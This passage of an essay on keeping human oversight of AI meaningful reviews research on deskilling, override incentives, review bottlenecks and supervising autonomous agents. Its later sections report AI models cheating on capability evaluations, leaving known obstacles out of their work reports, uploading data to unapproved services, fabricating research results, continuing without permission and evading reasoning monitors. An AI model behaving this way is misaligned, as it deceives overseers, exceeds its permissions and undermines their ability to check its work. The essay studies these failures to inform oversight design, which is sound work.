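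The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is closer to the Polish situation, since one hospital put the software in half of its rooms for three years. Detection without AI didn't decline, and the doctors who were good at it to begin with kept improving. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies and wasn't randomised, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a rapid, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller or slower one.

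### Learners who never build the skill

The evidence for never-skilling is stronger, though most of it comes from short experiments. The longest records are in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), which follows 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on set problems and compete for a rating, and nothing stops them from practising with AI. Yao linked some of these users to two elite contests, one for university teams and one for school pupils, that supervise finalists in person and allow no AI.

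Nobody recorded who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of AI use in the practice records. A programmer who submits a chatbot's solutions should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and make fewer quick retries after a failure.

Among users with no link to the elite contests, those with stronger traces of the AI pattern improved less. Traces one standard deviation stronger were associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear relationship among users who had reached the contests. The difference between the two groups was largest among people who began competing after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, came out in 2021. In the university finals, the newer contestants whose practice had moved furthest towards the AI pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.16 more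 on an average of 4.8.

Yao's explanation is that people use AI in two ways that look alike in the records. Some let it solve the problem, and others do the work themselves and use it for hints and checks. The qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, would eliminate those who let it solve the problem.

The evidence for this theory is thin. The result from the finals rests on 67 newer contestants. Established users didn't change their habits when ChatGPT appeared, and newer users differed most from older ones on problems that AI handles badly, so the traces may partly reflect something other than AI. Elite contestants also have coaches and teammates, and more of them than of the other users were left out of the main comparison because they had stopped practising. When Yao loosened the activity requirement, stronger traces were associated with smaller gains among elite contestants too.

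Randomised experiments support the basic idea more firmly. Riva and colleagues describe one with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised their practice grades in mathematics by 48% but lowered their marks by 17% in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss. In another experiment, 52 software developers learned a new programming library and then took a quiz. Those who had learned with AI scored about 50%, compared with 67% for those who had learned without it.

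A new claims handler could easily be in the same position. She and a colleague might approve the same figures and send equally good letters, and only testing them without the software would show which of them had learned how to value a kitchen.

### Minutes to weeks

Such experiments give employers only limited evidence about the effects of years of work with AI. Riva and colleagues say that the evidence mostly measures individual performance "over minutes to weeks". About half of the 21 main studies they list took measurements only during a session or straight after it. Just three looked at what working people could do without AI after months of using it: the Polish colonoscopy study, the call-centre study, in which agents worked faster during AI outages than they had before using AI, and an experiment with 133 patent lawyers.

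It is hard to separate the three effects in short sessions. In experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading tasks, those who lost their AI assistant after about ten minutes solved fewer problems than people who had never had it, and gave up more often. People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so the participants had probably got used to help and resented losing it. We can infer little from this about the effects of ten months of use.

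The lawyers' experiment is the most useful for an employer because it lasted three months and used real professionals. AI improved the juniors' drafting more than the seniors'. On a later task without AI, the seniors who had used it did better than those who hadn't, but the juniors who had used it did only about as well, on average, as those who hadn't. Yao adds that these juniors' scores were more spread out, with more good ones and more poor ones. Their better drafts were therefore a poor guide to what they had learned, and a manager judging them by those drafts would probably have promoted some of the wrong people.

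### Tools that teach, and skills nobody misses

AI can also build skill. Riva and colleagues cite a trial in which 194 physics students learned more, in less time, from a purpose-built AI tutor than from a well-designed class. In another experiment, ordinary chatbots raised undergraduates' scores on later tests without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain remained a week later. Students who asked for explanations gained more than those who had the chatbot write for them. In the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, less educated people who had used the assistant also did slightly better afterwards.

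Training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, according to research that Yao cites, although the gains went mostly to weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to think. In medicine, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better in their own colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

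Losing some skills does little harm. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that young surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they don't need to, because surgeons can now deal with many of those complications without open surgery. In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* (Rosenbluth), Robert Wachter, who chairs a department of medicine in San Francisco, makes a similar point about the stethoscope. It made older ways of examining the heart and lungs obsolete, and few patients have suffered as a result.

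Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist quoted in the same article, replies that AI is different because its performance can get worse as the world changes, so people have to supervise it for the long term. I find this convincing, but only for the skills that supervision uses. The claims handler can safely forget how to lay out a letter, but if she forgets what a slow leak does to the back of a kitchen unit, she can't tell when the software has missed the damage.

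Van de Sande and colleagues take a middle position, which they call skill reallocation. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and focus on something else, and that this becomes unsafe only if their institution fails to preserve the skills they need when the tool is unavailable or wrong.

### Practice without the software, and its price

The obvious remedy is to have people work without AI some of the time. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled "AI-off practice", in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without AI.

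Aviation has relied on regular practice to maintain pilots' skills for decades. The Polish team cites research showing that heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying, and Rosenbluth reports that pilots get special training to keep their skills sharp despite using autopilots. In Europe and the United States, pilots generally must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers, though some or all of these can be in a suitable simulator. Airline pilots also have to pass regular simulator checks, where an examiner can simulate an engine failure or turn off the autopilot. The airline pays for the simulator, the examiner and the crews' time away from passenger flights.

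In medicine, turning AI off so that doctors can maintain their skills may harm some patients. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which detection software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the benefit is anywhere near that large, doctors who practise on real patients without the software will miss growths it would have helped them find, which is a good argument for practising in simulations instead.

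Claims are easier to practise on. Valuing ten closed claims a week without the software, at 15 minutes each, would take the handler two and a half hours, or about 7% of a 37.5-hour week. Her mistakes would not affect customers, and she could check each valuation against the surveyor's figure already on file.

Switching the software off may not be enough to preserve skill, though. The Polish doctors worked without it in 648 of their 1,382 later examinations, far more unaided practice than an insurer would schedule. If their skill did decline, ordinary work with the software off didn't prevent it. Practice with immediate feedback might do better, but the colonoscopy studies didn't test that.

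### What an employer would have to measure

Output with the software on can't tell an insurer whether its handlers can still oversee it. Neither can the number of overrides. It would need these measurements:

- Unaided accuracy, on claims whose true value a surveyor has established. The insurer should test handlers before the software arrives, then perhaps every six months on new claims of similar difficulty.
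- The share of errors that handlers catch and correct with the software on, and the share of good figures they overrule. With software that is 90% accurate and handlers who overrule 2% of its good figures, they have to correct at least 18 in every 100 errors, or their checking lowers accuracy.
- The unaided accuracy of newcomers, compared with that of earlier recruits after the same time in the job. A department can look healthy for years because its veterans learned before the software came.
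- The same figures for a group that gets the software later. Otherwise a busy winter could look like a loss of skill, as it may have done in Poland.

The insurer could test whether handlers have lost skill or become inattentive by switching the software off for a few of them for two weeks. If their accuracy returns to its old level within a day or two, they probably still knew how to value a claim but had stopped looking carefully.

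To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 85% to 80%, the insurer needs roughly 900 test claims before and 900 after, which is more than most managers would expect. Thirty handlers could manage that with 30 claims each in each round. But one handler's score on 30 claims could easily be ten points out by chance, so the tests are much better at measuring the department's accuracy than any individual's. Riva and colleagues also recommend measuring unassisted competence to monitor the organisation, not to screen individuals, and a works council would have good reason to insist on that restriction.

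If the department corrects fewer than 18 of every 100 errors, the insurer can pay for more practice or send handlers only the claims where they still have knowledge the software lacks. Until one of these measures works, the insurer should stop telling customers and regulators that a person checks every payout.

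## Do workers have the time, authority and incentive to overrule AI?

Weekly practice and regular tests may maintain a handler's skills, but a skilled overseer can still fail because of how her employer organises the work. The counsellors in Polish job centres knew they could change the software's result, but they had good reasons not to. Article 26 of the AI Act will eventually require employers to give overseers authority, but how well overseers use it depends partly on what they could lose by using it.

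### What the boss can see

The Polish system recorded every change workers made, so it was safer for them to follow the software. Workers may overrule the software instead if the record shows how often they follow it.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". Each worker picked a category, then saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it if the two differed. An HR specialist would score the workers, and a higher score improved their chance of a second job at double the pay. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist would see only their final accuracy. For the others, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

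Workers whose switches to the AI's recommendation were visible switched on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for the other workers. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They were no more selective about which recommendations to follow. When Almog simulated cancelling 14% of the other group's switches at random, accuracy fell by almost the same amount.

Almog had removed most of the obvious reasons to worry. Workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task, with the same AI. Telling some of them that the specialist already knew about their good record made no difference. Their fear was realistic. When Almog later had rehired workers score each other, with pay that depended on choosing the accurate ones, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer.

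In this experiment the AI was more accurate than every worker, so almost any fall in reliance would reduce accuracy. Insurance claims handlers may know more than the software about unusual claims, so a little more independence could help there. But an insurer that shows a regulator its override rate as proof of oversight, or ranks handlers by that rate, gives handlers a reason to change correct figures.

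### Paying people to check

Most worries about oversight concern people who follow AI too much, and pay can cause that as well. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start with a perfectly rational worker who knows how accurate she and the AI are. A right answer earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and working out the answer herself takes effort worth λ. She does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

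P(AI is right) ≥ P(she is right) − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a right figure is worth 10 to the claims handler, a wrong one is worth −10, and valuing a claim herself takes effort equivalent to 6. A right figure is then worth 20 more to her than a wrong one, so the effort is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 6/20, or 30 percentage points. On the unusual claims, the software is right 45% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. That gain is only 25 points, so she should still approve the software's figure. A lecture on automation bias wouldn't change this, since she isn't making a mistake. The insurer would have to make checking quicker, or make right answers matter more to her.

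The researchers tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. The maximum pay was the same in all three groups.

| Pay for a right answer | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Accuracy on images where people beat the AI | Images finished |
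|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p, however reached | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it oneself | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it oneself when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced reliance on the AI, but only the targeted one raised accuracy. Many people offered the flat bonus clicked "solve" to earn it and then entered the AI's answer anyway.

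The changes in reliance are large enough to trust, but the changes in overall accuracy are much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy changes as statistically significant, though they are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be well within chance with 60 people in each group. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 correct images in five minutes for that group and about 16.3 for the group without a bonus. An employer who pays for careful checking therefore has to accept less output or add staff.

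A targeted bonus also works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors. For the claims desk, it might be simpler to have a surveyor value a random sample of claims and reward handlers for accuracy on those, whether or not they followed the software.

### Twice the output, the same six hours

A bonus can't make up for a lack of time to review. A handler who spends six hours a day checking insurance claims, at ninety seconds each, gets through 240. If the insurer takes on twice as many claims with the same staff, she has 45 seconds for each. Opening the photographs and reading the invoice takes a minute, so she can't finish looking at a claim, though she is as skilled as before. She could keep to ninety seconds and leave half the claims unread, or glance at all of them and approve nearly everything.

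*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling each engineer's output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go into the product.

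The records cover 802 developers. Among the 564 who were active in at least three months, average monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical code change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The company handled the extra load mostly by moving review to software.

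| Share of code changes that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. The one difference from the simple example is that the company, besides giving each change less attention, let nearly a third of them through with no human reader.

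The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, didn't rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the thinner review had let through a lot of bad code that quickly broke things, reverts should have risen sharply.

A stable revert rate shows much less about slower or quieter damage:

- Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can undo the change, and fewer people were now reading the code.
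- Developers may repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Reverts also miss code that works today but is hard to maintain.
- The rate is a share of a growing total. By the researchers' estimate, each developer's reverts grew 1.4 times while all their changes grew 1.8 times, so there were more bad changes to deal with.

The stable rate could also weaken the case for human review, because automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may never have caught much. About half of all changes received silent approval from the start. Planting faults would have tested this directly, but nobody did so. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools.

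In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to match each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases of finished software by 30%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that the 30% comes from the earlier tools, because agents that work alone can't release software directly. The number of new apps rose in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not.

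Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at the next stage is 0.25, which means that more AI-written code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review, test and launch it. They infer the bottleneck without having watched reviewers at work, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. If they are right, though, human review is holding back much of the gain that employers hoped for, and employers will be tempted to send work around the reviewers, as He and colleagues observed.

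### When the software works alone for a day

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mid-2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours half the time, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI has released stronger models since. METR didn't trust the estimate because the model broke the rules in so many runs. Counting those runs as successes would have raised it to more than 270 hours. Supervisors face a similar difficulty, because a finished task can look like a success until they find out how the agent did it.

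Suppose the insurer gives an agent a flooded house. Over a day it writes to the policyholder, collects three quotes, queries one of them, reads the surveyor's report and drafts a settlement. If the handler checked all of this she would spend nearly as long as if she had done it herself. Her job now has three parts:

1. Before the agent starts, she sets the goal and the limits, such as how much it may commit and when it must stop and ask her.
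2. At the end she judges the settlement.
3. In between, or afterwards, she decides which few of its several hundred steps to open.

The change is still under way at most companies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Experiments suggest that people are poor at judging an AI agent's results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies of an agent that works in a web browser, each with 12 people. One task was to calculate what a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, although a person was supervising and could see a log of the agent's steps.

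The team then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, but their verdicts were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people who missed one with the old display. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Samples of 12 are too small to measure any of these effects well, but the results suggest that a clearer display isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself.

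*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people on programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent fault that the checks missed. People readily found the faults that made the checks fail. They remained highly confident but often missed the silent ones, because they ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, or misread the evidence when they had it.

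The researchers had also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several checked its work less when rushed. One stopped checking an agent's work once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. These accounts give a new reason to follow Bainbridge's old advice to make failures obvious.

### Agents that leave things out

The handler's judgement of the flood claim depends heavily on the agent's own account of the work it did. If the agent couldn't open the surveyor's report and estimated the damage from photographs, she needs to know. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind of work but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System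 Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models left obstacles out of their reports more often in two tests. An obstacle could be as simple as a missing file. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced the omissions. But an insurer that builds its own agent on the model may not know that it needs such instructions. A claims handler who reads only the final report can't tell a claim that went smoothly from one where the agent left out an obstacle.

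Agents can also fail to report choices that they don't treat as obstacles. If the handler doesn't say whether to repair or replace a damaged floor, the agent will choose, and its choice may determine the payout. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring software can find consequential choices that an agent didn't report to the user, and point to evidence that the user can check. Those findings would be much more useful to the handler than a summary.

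### What one person can still oversee

People can still set goals and limits for an agent that takes many steps, because the effort doesn't grow with the number of steps. The limits should be built into the software wherever possible. If the agent can't pay out more than £5,000 without the handler's approval, nobody has to watch for larger payments. The handler can also still approve steps that are hard to undo, provided there are only a few. If she gets 200 approval requests a day, she will go back to approving them without checking.

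Checking a random sample can still reveal common errors. Suppose AI agents close 4,000 claims a month and 5% of them contain a fault. If the handler opens 60 at random, she has a 95% chance of picking at least one faulty claim. If she recognises only half of the faults she sees, her chance of finding one is still 78%. The insurer would learn that something is wrong, although most of the 200 faulty claims would go through.

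A small sample will probably miss rare errors. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 of its employees' coding tasks. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. At that rate, 4,000 claims would include about ten such cases. A sample of 60 would have a 14% chance of containing one, and the handler would have to open about 1,200 claims to be 95% sure of finding one. To catch these errors, she needs other tools, such as automatic checks that make silent faults visible, logs that the agent can't edit, and a second AI system that reads every step. The second system may miss some errors too. OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

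Checking every output by eye isn't sustainable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that output review can't reliably catch agents' errors at all, so people have to supervise while the agent works. That is right for tasks where a mistake would be serious and irreversible, but it takes one person per agent and loses most of the saving from using agents.

Employers also need to find out whether anyone still understands the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of work and have the people responsible explain it without AI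 help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything.

This proposal is untested and was written for AI laboratories, but an insurer could copy it by asking a claims handler to explain three of last month's settlements. This has an advantage over counting overrides, because a handler who understands the claims can pass whether or not she followed the AI agent. The proposal also gives the auditor the authority to stop work, which a handler with a backlog rarely feels she has.

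The number of agents has to fit the number of reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If a review takes 20 minutes, a reviewer with six hours a day can do 18. She can support about 46 tasks a day from the first system or 61 from the second, and about a quarter of the results would still be unreliable. An insurer that wants 200 tasks a day from her has to hire more reviewers, buy a system that needs less review, or run fewer agents.

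Sometimes a task should not be given to AI at all. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. The model had become better at complex tasks but less reliable at explaining what it had done, and it sometimes carried on without asking permission. An insurer could apply the same standard to a single use. If an agent's reports on fire claims leave out what went wrong, and no automatic check can reveal it, handlers should do those claims themselves.
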